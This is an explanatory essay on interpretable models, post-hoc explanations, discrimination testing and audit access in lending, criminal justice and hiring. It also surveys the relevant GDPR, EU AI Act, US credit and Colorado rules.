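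Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms in accurate additive models are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike restricts each term to a single smooth bump. On six datasets, the restricted models were about as accurate as a standard additive model and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pair terms. An auditor may find the small loss of accuracy worthwhile, because it is easier to judge whether one bump makes sense than whether a jagged surface does.

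No single kind of interpretable model is best everywhere. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a number, the most accurate methods were explainable boosting machines (the kind of model Amsterdam used) and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data. For sorting cases into two categories, as in approving or refusing a loan, the ranking varied by dataset. Methods that optimised for sparsity took much longer to train. The study compared interpretable models only with each other, so its results can help a bank choose among them but don't show whether a black box would be more accurate.

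Additive models are weakest when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out. Suppose borrowers default exactly when an odd number of three yes-or-no facts are true, and all eight combinations are equally common. Among borrowers who share the same answers to any one or two of the facts, half default, so an additive model would find no pattern even if it included pairs. A decision tree that asked about all three facts would be right every time, and with only eight endpoints it would be easy to read. A bank that gets poor results from one interpretable method should therefore try another kind before concluding that it needs a black box.

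The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, large neural networks trained on many tables that can then make predictions about a new one from examples. They are black boxes, but they could help build readable models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses them to choose which combinations of inputs an additive model should include. An additive model with ten well-chosen pairs of inputs would be far easier to check than one with thousands.

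### Images and text

The case for interpretable models is weakest for images, sound and text. Unlike a column labelled "income", a single pixel means nothing by itself, and a formula that used only five pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage here, and propose building networks whose reasoning people can partly follow.

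One such network classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head resembles one typical sparrow's head and its throat resembles another's. The network adds up these similarities to reach its answer, so they are part of the calculation and not a post-hoc explanation. Rudin says these networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But the network also calculates the similarities, and a person can see that it counted two heads as alike without knowing whether the reason was their shape, their colour or the lighting.

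Rudin describes a black-box network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and showed what type of machine had taken them. Rudin says this would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even with an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on the claim about explanations, since saliency maps did little to reveal a planted hospital tag to people who weren't looking for it.

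For text, an employer could have staff or software extract a few facts from each CV, such as years of experience, and score those with a readable formula. The score would ignore everything else in the CV. If a language model extracted the facts, its biases could also distort them, and this wouldn't be visible in the formula.

### Are simple models fairer?

The Broward results suggest that simplicity alone does little for fairness. Angelino and colleagues found that their rule lists had much the same gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants as COMPAS. None of the best lists included race, even when CORELS was allowed to use it. But the rules depend on age and prior offences, and Black defendants in the data were on average younger and had more recorded crimes (4.4 compared with 2.6).

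The rule list does make the source of the gap obvious. Its third rule applies to people with more than three prior offences, so anyone can ask whether the police record offences equally in every neighbourhood. The list doesn't contain the answer, and a judge who thinks a criminal record is a proper basis for the prediction may see no need to ask.

Simple models can do well on other measures. Wang and colleagues checked whether people in Kentucky with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race or sex. Two interpretable models roughly passed this test for Black and white people and for men and women, but results for other racial groups were less consistent. The Arnold Public Safety Assessment, a published points system already in use there, failed it at higher scores. Chouldechova's result implies that a model can pass this test and still have unequal false positive rates.

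Correcting an unfair model may also make it harder to understand. Wang and colleagues note that techniques for enforcing fairness generally transform the data or the model in ways that people can't interpret. A large Rashomon set, meaning a large set of models that are about equally accurate, might help because it may contain models with smaller disparities as well as simple ones. But finding one of each doesn't prove that any model in the set is both simple and fair.

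### When a simple model is secret

A simple model doesn't help outsiders who aren't allowed to see it. COMPAS is probably an example. According to its documentation, the score for violent reoffending is a weighted sum of a defendant's age, age at first arrest, education and work, history of violence, and history of breaking release conditions. Rudin concludes that COMPAS would be interpretable if its maker published it.

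Secrecy matters more because the questionnaire asks, for example, how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage and whether the defendant's mother was ever arrested. Without the weights, a defendant can't tell how much these answers change the score.

Companies that sell predictions also have a reason to avoid simple models, because customers are unlikely to pay a licence fee for three short rules, and a short formula is easy to copy. If the bank in the earlier examples let outsiders submit invented applicants and see their scores, they could work out the formula from four applicants, one as a baseline and three that each change a different input. Rudin warns that this gives sellers an incentive to make secret models more complicated than necessary.

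Rudin and colleagues accept that secrecy can reward companies for research, and that Northpointe put years of work into COMPAS. They argue that courts don't need to offer this reward, because academics have been willing to build equally accurate models at no cost to the justice system. Rudin also suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model and then publishing it. This is more plausible for courts than for banks, which compete with each other and may want to keep a better credit model to themselves.

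Publishing a complicated model lets outsiders see at least which inputs it uses and run it themselves, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's 500 decision trees. They can do neither with an unpublished points formula, even if it is simple enough to explain in a minute.

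## Does accountability require an interpretable model?

People who want a bank to account for its decisions may have different questions. A regulator wants to know whether the decisions show a pattern of discrimination, while a refused applicant wants to know what counted against them, whether the bank had its facts right and whether they have grounds for a challenge.

Researchers disagree about what the bank should have to do in response. Some want it to use an interpretable model. Others would accept explanations of individual decisions, tests of outcomes, or proof that the bank followed its own rules.

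### A ban on unnecessary black boxes

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation should use a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies would have to make sure no such model existed before selling a black box, and Rudin suggests that selling an unnecessary one could count as false advertising.

Part of Rudin's argument is that companies may not bear the consequences of their models' mistakes. For example, a prisoner may serve years too long because of an error in a complicated risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. Rudin's other example is BreezoMeter, whose model supplied Google with air quality ratings during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while other models showed dangerous pollution and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin expects that outsiders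 will never find out why.

A readable model also lets its users see what it leaves out. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to consider themselves. Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A judge who assumes the score already covers the charge will give the charge too little weight, and a list of the score's main factors may not correct the mistake, because it doesn't show what the score leaves out.

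The hard part of the rule is deciding when two models perform "equally well". Suppose the bank tests a black box and a readable formula on 1,000 past loans. On 35 loans only the black box is right, and on 25 only the formula is, so the black box is one percentage point more accurate. McNemar's test gives (35 − 25)² / 60 ≈ 1.7, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The bank can point to its black box's higher score, but a critic can reply that the difference may be due to chance. Whether the models count as equal then depends on who has to prove their case, and Rudin would put that burden on the seller.

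Rudin's weaker proposal avoids this problem. Any organisation that introduces a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. A regulator could then decide whether ten more correct decisions per thousand are worth a model that nobody can read. Rudin concedes that an overly broad ban could discourage companies from doing useful work. Interpretability also has no all-purpose definition, so someone would have to decide which models qualify in each field.

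Refused applicants gain most from either rule, because a readable formula lets them catch a mistyped income or object to a deduction for their postcode. Regulators gain less, because they may still need each group's results to find bias, as Amsterdam did even though its model was readable.

### Explaining a decision without opening the model

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, argue that a refused applicant can get an adequate answer without a readable model. They wrote for a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, which looked at when American law makes people explain their decisions. The occasions vary a great deal, but the content is fairly consistent: people want to know whether and how certain factors affected the result. An explanation should therefore answer at least one of three questions:

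- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

Doshi-Velez and colleagues see no need to trace the calculations inside a model, just as nobody expects a loan officer to explain a decision by describing signals between neurons. An examiner can change the inputs and see how the output changes.

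Suppose the bank keeps its formula secret but lets an examiner submit applications and see their scores. For the refused applicant, an average income would add ten points and an unlisted postcode only five, so income was the main factor. The postcode didn't decide the case, because the applicant would still have had only 40 points without the deduction. A neighbour who earns £42,000 and has also spent five years in the job scores 47 and is refused. The same application from an unlisted postcode scores 52 and is approved, so the neighbour was refused because of the postcode.

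Doshi-Velez and colleagues turn these questions into two technical requirements. The explanation must be local, and it must have counterfactual faithfulness, meaning it correctly predicts what the model would do if the facts changed. Someone who is told they were refused a loan because of low income can reasonably expect to get one once their income rises. Counterfactual faithfulness is much the same as local fidelity, so an examiner can count how often an explanation meets this requirement. A regulator could therefore require faithful explanations in a certain share of cases and let the model use more complicated logic in the rest.

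Explanations take time and money, so Doshi-Velez and colleagues don't want to require them for every decision. They find that people generally demand an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is some reason to suspect one. A refused loan meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet for an applicant who sees only their own refusal, since discrimination may be visible only across many cases. In some areas of American law, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one group are enough to require an explanation from the decision-maker.

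The bank also has to save the original inputs and the model it was using at the time of the decision, because the examiner needs both. A doctor can usually reconstruct the reasons for a diagnosis months later, but a computer system keeps only what its designers set it up to store. Examiners also can't look for proxies for a characteristic, such as age, that nobody recorded. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore want the law to let companies collect protected attributes, but only for checking the system.

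They compare explanation with two other tools:

| Tool | Where it works best | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretical guarantee | Problems that people can specify completely, such as encryption or counting votes | Few real decisions are like this |
| Statistical evidence | Outcomes that people can define, where they can afford to wait for some bad results | It can't settle who was at fault in one case |
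| Explanation | Unclear objectives and inputs that may be wrong | It takes engineering work and may rule out a more accurate system |

They think society might accept a slightly less accurate lending system if it could verify that the system doesn't discriminate. But they say some discrimination may show up only in aggregate. An examiner who asked only about the effect of race, for instance, would miss the postcode deduction.

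### When the bank chooses the explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues' three questions have definite answers if an independent examiner asks them. But the bank usually writes the explanation, and *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes it nearly worthless to an applicant who distrusts the bank. The paper distinguishes cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, in which whoever gives the explanation stands to lose if it exposes a fault.

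People who explain themselves to each other repeatedly have a reason to be honest, because they lose trust later if an explanation is false. But a refused applicant may deal with the bank only once. The bank also doesn't have to lie, because many true explanations fit the same decision. On the German loan data mentioned earlier, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. A bank with that many to choose from could easily pick one that left out the postcode.

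The choice of model gives a company further freedom over its explanations. When Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a boosted-tree model of the German data, fewer than half of them also worked for a logistic regression. In another test, on medical data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even where they agreed. SHAP charts may not show whether a model has learned anything. On a breast cancer dataset, the charts for a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same kind of model trained on random labels. Other researchers have shown that a company can deliberately make its explanations look innocuous.

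Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the company's explanations. To check whether an explanation matches the model, the examiner must be able to query the model, and an examiner who can query it can test its decisions for discrimination directly. With the source code and training data, the examiner could catch crude manipulation but could not prove that the company had picked the right explanation, because no single right explanation exists.

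This is slightly overstated. Yadav and colleagues showed that truthful explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an examiner needs, though they assumed an honest lender. A regulator could also specify the explanation method in advance. That would stop banks from picking whichever method suits them, even if the specified method weren't uniquely correct. Banks could still choose among models, however.

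The more practical remedy is to let the applicant choose the question. A bank that must name some change that would have secured the loan can choose from many. But if the applicant asks whether the same application would have succeeded from an unlisted postcode, there is only one true answer, and an examiner can verify it with a single query. This is the second of Doshi-Velez and colleagues' questions, and it protects the applicant only if the bank can't choose the factor.

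Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism not to apply to interpretable models, but they know of no research that has tested such models in an adversarial setting. A bank may have many readable formulas of similar accuracy, and it could pick the one that suits it best. But once it publishes the formula it uses, everyone can see the choice and argue about it.

### Testing the results

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that discrimination should be easier to prove against an algorithm than against a person, even if nobody can read the algorithm. A hiring manager may lie about their reasons or not know them, and can't reliably say what they would have done if the applicant had been a man. Statistics often can't prove discrimination either. If a firm has hired ten people for a job in five years, and 20 qualifications might be relevant,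 nobody can tell whether it preferred men to equally qualified women.

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, the program that scores applicants, from the trainer, the program that produces the screener. People make the important choices when they set up the trainer: which past cases it learns from, what it has to predict and which inputs it may use. For example, a police force that trains a model to predict how many arrests applicants will make will recruit officers who are good at making arrests and pass over those who are good at building trust. Investigators can examine each of these choices, run the algorithm as often as they like, and work out how much each choice contributed to a gap between groups. Some of the gap may have another cause, such as one group having gone to worse schools.

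Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, traced the health algorithm's bias to the choice of costs as the thing to predict. This kind of investigation needs much more than a table of approval rates. Kleinberg and colleagues want a legal duty to store the training data, the objective and the model, and warn that without safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect. Some systems, such as those that place online adverts, change so fast that their owners may keep no copy of the version that made a particular decision.

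Gillis and Spiess, in *Big Data and Discrimination*, give another reason to test results instead of reading models. They simulated borrowers from real Boston mortgage applications and drew ten samples from the same population. On each sample, they trained a lasso, a method that builds a weighted formula from a limited set of variables. The formulas used quite different variables, but each racial group's predictions looked much alike across the ten formulas. An auditor who read all ten might have given ten different explanations of the gap between racial groups.

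They also trained a random forest on the simulated data. Removing race from its inputs barely changed the gap. Also removing the ten variables most correlated with race reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

Gillis and Spiess therefore propose a "discrimination stress test", in which a regulator checks a lender's model in advance. Blattner, Stark and colleagues later took up this kind of check. The lender wouldn't need to collect data on race, because the regulator's test population would include it. The results depend heavily on that population. In the simulation, one model treated racial groups similarly in the more rural areas around Boston and quite differently in the more urban county. To compare lenders fairly, regulators would have to use the same population for all of them, and they would have to keep it secret so that lenders couldn't tune their models to pass.

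Such a test would give a regulator much of what it needs, but it would do little for a refused applicant. Gillis and Spiess acknowledge that their formulas still differed in their predictions for some individuals, and that chance may determine which formula a lender ends up with. An applicant could be approved under one formula and refused under another that treats the groups just as well. They couldn't learn this from the stress test, or find out whether the bank had entered the right income. Seeing the actual formula would at least show them what counted in their case, even if its list of variables was arbitrary.

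### Choosing the right outcome test

Even for a regulator, an outcome test can give the wrong answer. A common test compares approval rates by race while holding every other recorded factor constant. Suppose people in the listed postcodes repay as often as anyone else with the same income and job history, so nothing justifies the deduction. Two applicants with the same income, years in the job and postcode always get the same decision, whatever their race. The test finds no racial gap because holding postcode constant amounts to accepting it as a legitimate reason.

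Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, hold only one thing constant, the risk that the decision is supposed to be about. In lending, an analyst would first estimate each applicant's chance of repaying from all the available information, and then fit

chance of approval = group's constant + slope × estimated chance of repaying

The difference between two groups' constants is the disparity that repayment can't justify. In the postcode example, the minority's constant would be lower because its members more often lose points for an address that doesn't affect repayment.

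Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 57% of the Black pedestrians they stopped and 44% of the white ones. Holding all recorded factors constant reduced the gap from 13 percentage points to 3 or 4. But among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon, the gap was about 15 points. Officers had often recorded reasons such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly.

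The method depends on good estimates of risk, but police know for certain whether someone had a weapon only if they searched them. Similarly, a bank doesn't know for certain whether the people it refused would have repaid a loan. Jung and colleagues calculated that large gaps would remain even if their estimates for police frisks were wrong, on average, by half the overall rate at which frisks found weapons, which was 1.7%.

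Another common test uses only the outcomes of decisions. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its other borrowers, the bank may be holding them to a higher standard. But comparing average repayment rates can mislead. Suppose a bank lends to everyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. If most approved applicants in one group have a 95% chance and most in the other have a 75% chance, the test will suggest discrimination against the first group, although the bank applied the same standard to both.

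Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, found that this kind of test indicated discrimination against white people in a third of California's large police agencies. In lending, their version would suggest discrimination only if the bank approved a group's members less often and those it approved repaid more often. With this version, they found consistent evidence of discrimination against racial minorities across the state.

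Before choosing a test, the regulator therefore has to decide what could justify a difference between groups, even if the model is readable or the dataset is large.

### Proving that the bank followed its rules

Explanations and outcome tests both rely on the examined model being the one the bank used. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) focus on proving this in *Accountable Algorithms*. They want decision-makers to show "procedural regularity", meaning that they announced a set of rules in advance and applied the same rules in every case.

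Publishing a system's source code doesn't make it accountable. Most people can't read code, experts often can't predict what it will do, and the code of a machine-learning system shows how the model learned but not what it learned. Even if a bank publishes a clear rule, an applicant can't tell whether the bank applied it to them or an official singled them out. Kroll and colleagues add that some rules need to stay partly secret, such as those for choosing tax returns to audit or passengers to search.

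Rudin doubts that secrecy is usually justified, because a well-designed score should be hard to game. For example, people who improve their credit score should become better borrowers in the process. This standard is reasonable for credit but works less well for tax audits, where someone who knows which returns the authority checks can avoid attention without paying more tax.

Kroll and colleagues' solution includes two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. To make a commitment before taking applications, the bank runs its model file and a secret random number through a public function that produces a short code, and publishes the code. Outsiders can't work out the model from the code, and the bank can't later find a different file that gives the same code. If a court demands the file, it can recompute the code and confirm that the bank hasn't swapped the model. A zero-knowledge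 proof would let the bank prove that the committed model gave this applicant 35 points without revealing the model to anyone. Similar techniques can prove that a model didn't use race.

Kroll and colleagues say these tools, which suit systems designed for oversight from the start, are much more powerful than anything that can be added later. But they also accept that a regular procedure may be a bad one. For example, the bank could prove that it deducted five points from every applicant in a listed postcode, as it had promised.

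The law professor Pauline Kim makes this objection in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017). She argues that the causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code, so even careful designers may build existing prejudice into a system, and only its actual results can show whether it has discriminatory effects. This is a convincing argument for using results to show a pattern, but the records are still necessary because an auditor who tests a model also needs to know that the bank used that same model on its customers.

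In a talk also called *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll observed that people who suspect a process went wrong have little recourse. A proof of regularity could reassure refused applicants that the decision followed the rules, but it would not show which fact about them led to the refusal.

### How much access auditors need

If regulators test models instead of trusting explanations, someone must decide what companies have to hand over. When the European Union was drafting its AI legislation, Google argued that testing a system's inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify it than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

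An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thinks to try. A developer who knows the tests can correct the answers to those cases and leave the underlying fault in place. Outputs also don't show which part of a system produced them. For example, if an employer's language model has a filter that blocks offensive replies, an auditor who sees only the filtered answers can't study the model separately. Training data and development records would help auditors trace a fault to the decision that caused it.

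Companies object that auditors could leak valuable models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis through an interface that stops them from copying the weights, or having them work in secure rooms under legal duties of confidentiality, as auditors in other industries do.

For detecting discrimination, the case for giving auditors records and data is stronger than the case for giving them weights. Kleinberg and colleagues' method requires the training data and the objective. In Rotterdam, the journalists had the complete model but lacked the records they needed to calculate error rates. The studies of language models' internals described earlier didn't find a biased decision in ordinary use that an output test had missed. Weights may matter more when an auditor suspects that a developer has prepared a model for the test. Bordt and colleagues think examiners should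 rely on queries instead of explanations, but they also say that nobody yet knows how much queries alone can establish.

### Do people have a right to an explanation?

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the refused applicant's claim to an explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People have to live with the decisions of banks, employers and welfare offices. To look after their own interests, they need to know the rules, so that they can plan ahead and contest decisions that were mistaken or unfair. The applicant's claim doesn't depend on whether the bank discriminates, because a bank with excellent approval rates for every group could still leave its applicants unable to do either.

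Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reply in *No Right to an Explanation* that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. The other works discussed here also give reasons to doubt the case for a right to explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues stress the cost of providing explanations. Kroll and colleagues think most people are poorly equipped to review a computerised decision, and note that someone who looks only at their own case can't see how a rule treats different groups. Bordt and colleagues quote the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who warn that a right to explanation could create a "transparency fallacy", in which companies appear to comply without giving anyone useful information.

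These are good reasons not to make individuals responsible for finding discrimination. They are weaker against Vredenburgh's argument, because applicants know things about their own lives that no auditor does. Glenn Rodríguez, who found the mistake on his own COMPAS form, needed to know what his score would have been with the correct entry. He could have learned this from a published formula, or from an independent examiner who reran the secret one. His case supports a right to that answer, but not a right to an interpretable model in particular.

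### Should machines meet a higher standard than people?

John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), suspect that critics who want to see an algorithm's inner workings are applying a double standard. Judges and loan officers explain their decisions by giving reasons, and nobody asks to inspect their brains. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), defend a double standard for some situations, including automated transport.

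Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend holding machines to the same standard as people for now. An organisation shouldn't escape a duty to explain by handing a decision to a computer, and shouldn't have to explain a computer's decision if a person could have made it without explanation. But some of the differences they describe between people and machines are reasons to ask more of machines. American law doesn't make juries explain their verdicts, partly because public pressure might push them towards popular but legally wrong decisions. Experienced doctors don't have to justify every diagnosis to a colleague, because that would leave less time for patients. Public pressure doesn't sway an algorithm, and once engineers have built the means to store and rerun its decisions, another test takes little extra work. A hidden fault in one model can also affect tens of thousands of people, many more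 than the customers of one prejudiced loan officer.

These reasons support a higher standard for evidence about patterns, which investigators can rarely get from human decision-makers. They don't show that a refused applicant deserves a fuller explanation from a bank that uses a model than from one that uses loan officers, because the applicant has the same interest in correcting a mistake either way.

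Holding only machines to a higher standard can also do harm. When Amsterdam gave up Smart Check, welfare applicants went back to caseworkers who had biases of their own.

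## What explanations and tests does the law require?

None of the main European and American laws on automated decisions requires a bank to use an interpretable model. Most require some account of the decision for the person it affects, and a few require a comparison between groups. A company can often meet one of these requirements without producing anything needed for the other.

### Meaningful information under the GDPR

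Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to an explanation of the particular decision appears only in the preamble, which is not binding by itself.

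In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). The court rejected the argument that these articles don't apply to credit agencies because the agency only supplies a score and the bank decides.

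The EU Court of Justice explained what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate.

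Another Austrian court then had to decide what the agency should hand over, and it appointed an expert, who listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

In the earlier bank examples, this list would give the refused applicant the complete calculation, including the postcode deduction. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores the agency produced with the same rule in the six months before and after, so that CK could check the information. The Austrian court had reason to want such a check because the score Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed suggested that CK's credit was good.

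The CJEU instead requires a company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Sending a complex formula isn't enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

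A counterfactual explanation can therefore satisfy European law even if the model is a black box. If the bank told the refused applicant only what income would have secured the loan, the applicant could object that the bank had left out part of the procedure. But Article 15 does not entitle the applicant to learn how many people from each ethnic group live in the listed postcodes, or how often the bank refuses each group.

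Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU rejected this blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests case by case. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as review in private. The review lets an independent body compare the explanation with the model, which CK could not do.

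The European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* in the summer of 2026.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including most that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or determine eligibility for welfare benefits. Under Article 13, the provider of such a system must make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

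A supplier could probably meet this requirement with a black-box system, suitable instructions and explanation software, although it sounds close to a demand for interpretability. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* that the Act sets obligations without concrete technical requirements. The Act uses "transparency" broadly, to include technical documentation and information about what a system can do.

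Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person affected by a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The organisation using the system has to answer. According to Agent Liability EU's compliance guide, *EU AI Act Article 86*, the provider only has to supply the information needed for the answer.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. For the systems described above, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same date.

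Article 13 has been postponed, but Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026. It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet, because the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in Section 1, which doesn't apply until December 2027.

The amendment also keeps an exemption for systems already in use by then, which the Act will cover only if their design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that starts using a credit model in the summer of 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may never owe its customers an explanation under the Act. It would still owe them one under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

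### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) describes the rules in Regulation B, which implements the Act. The lender must give the principal reasons, and they must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. It doesn't have to explain how each factor affected the result. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

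In one of the commentary's sample methods, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Because the bank's formula is linear, these differences equal the refused applicant's SHAP values. The letter would therefore give income as the main reason, followed by area of residence.

With a complex model, the lender must find another way to identify the principal reasons. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer credit, warned that a model's complexity is no excuse for failing to give those reasons. It added that explanations based on "approximate models" may not be accurate enough, which is a problem for methods such as LIME. A circular is only guidance, and the CFPB had been more relaxed about algorithms under the previous administration, but the accuracy requirement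 comes from Regulation B and its commentary.

*Five policy uses* reports that analysts think many post-hoc methods can comply with the duty to give accurate reasons. It also suggests that the duty may lead cautious lenders to prefer interpretable models for important decisions. If so, the law encourages interpretable models without requiring them.

Congress wanted these letters to prevent discrimination as well as to educate borrowers. In 1976 the Senate argued that knowing they must explain their decisions would discourage lenders from discriminating. An officer of one lender has similarly said that the duty makes developers ask whether they would be comfortable publicly admitting that they use each variable. Other analysts reply that the letters are rarely clear or useful to recipients. The Senate's argument also applies only to variables that would look bad in a letter, and "area of residence"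 may not look bad.

### One refusal, two kinds of evidence

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications from members of an ethnic minority and 1,000 from everyone else, and approves 360 of the minority applications and 480 of the others. The adverse impact ratio is 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75.

The refused applicant's letter is accurate, but nobody could work out this ratio from it. The applicant would receive the same letter if the minority were no more common in the listed postcodes than elsewhere, although the deduction would then no longer fall mainly on the minority. Even a neighbour who earns £42,000, and whose letter gives area of residence as the only reason, couldn't tell these two situations apart.

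If the bank published the ratio and sent no letters, the applicant and the neighbour would both see 0.75, even though the postcode deduction decided the neighbour's case but not the applicant's. Another bank could report the same figure without using postcodes if its minority applicants had lower incomes. The ratio might justify an investigation of the bank, but neither applicant could learn from it what to correct or contest.

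### Accounts of a decision that omit the reasons

Some laws require less than Regulation B does. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law before it took effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about credit, jobs, housing, public benefits and several other matters. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new law.

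Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the organisation must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the automated system played. People can then ask for the system's name and version and the kinds of personal data it used. They can also correct factual errors and, where "commercially reasonable", have a person reconsider the decision.

The reviewer must be able to understand the principal factors behind the output. The law does not clearly entitle the applicant to learn those factors, although the state's attorney general must issue rules on what the notices should contain. Federal law already requires a lender to give its reasons, but an employer might tell a rejected candidate only that software ranked the applications and that the ranking affected the result. Organisations may also withhold trade secrets, provided they say they have done so.

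Much therefore depends on the reviewer, who by law must not "default to the system output". The European Commission's experiment with professionals suggests that a reviewer who sees one case at a time may still miss a pattern of bias.

Colorado's 2024 law would have imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but its replacement drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law doesn't require a bias audit either, but it leaves existing discrimination law in place and provides that using an automated system is no defence.

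Criminal courts have accepted even less information. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin judge had violated his right to due process by considering his COMPAS score at sentencing, because the formula was secret and he couldn't challenge its accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the score. It said that judges must not treat a score as decisive, and it required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn them that the formula is secret and that studies have questioned whether the tool treats minority offenders fairly. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

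Checking the inputs is useful, but Glenn Rodríguez found an error on his form and still couldn't show that it had changed his score. A judge who reads the warning that a tool may be unfair to a group can't tell from it how to adjust one defendant's score.

Idaho took a different approach in a 2019 law on the tools that courts use before trial. *Five policy uses* cites the law as an example of a broad requirement for transparency about models and data. The public can inspect the material used to build and validate a tool, and the developer can't refuse by claiming a trade secret. But a developer could still publish a model too complicated for anyone to follow.

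### Laws that require a comparison of groups

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to a pure outcome test. Since July 2023 the city has enforced the law's rule that employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

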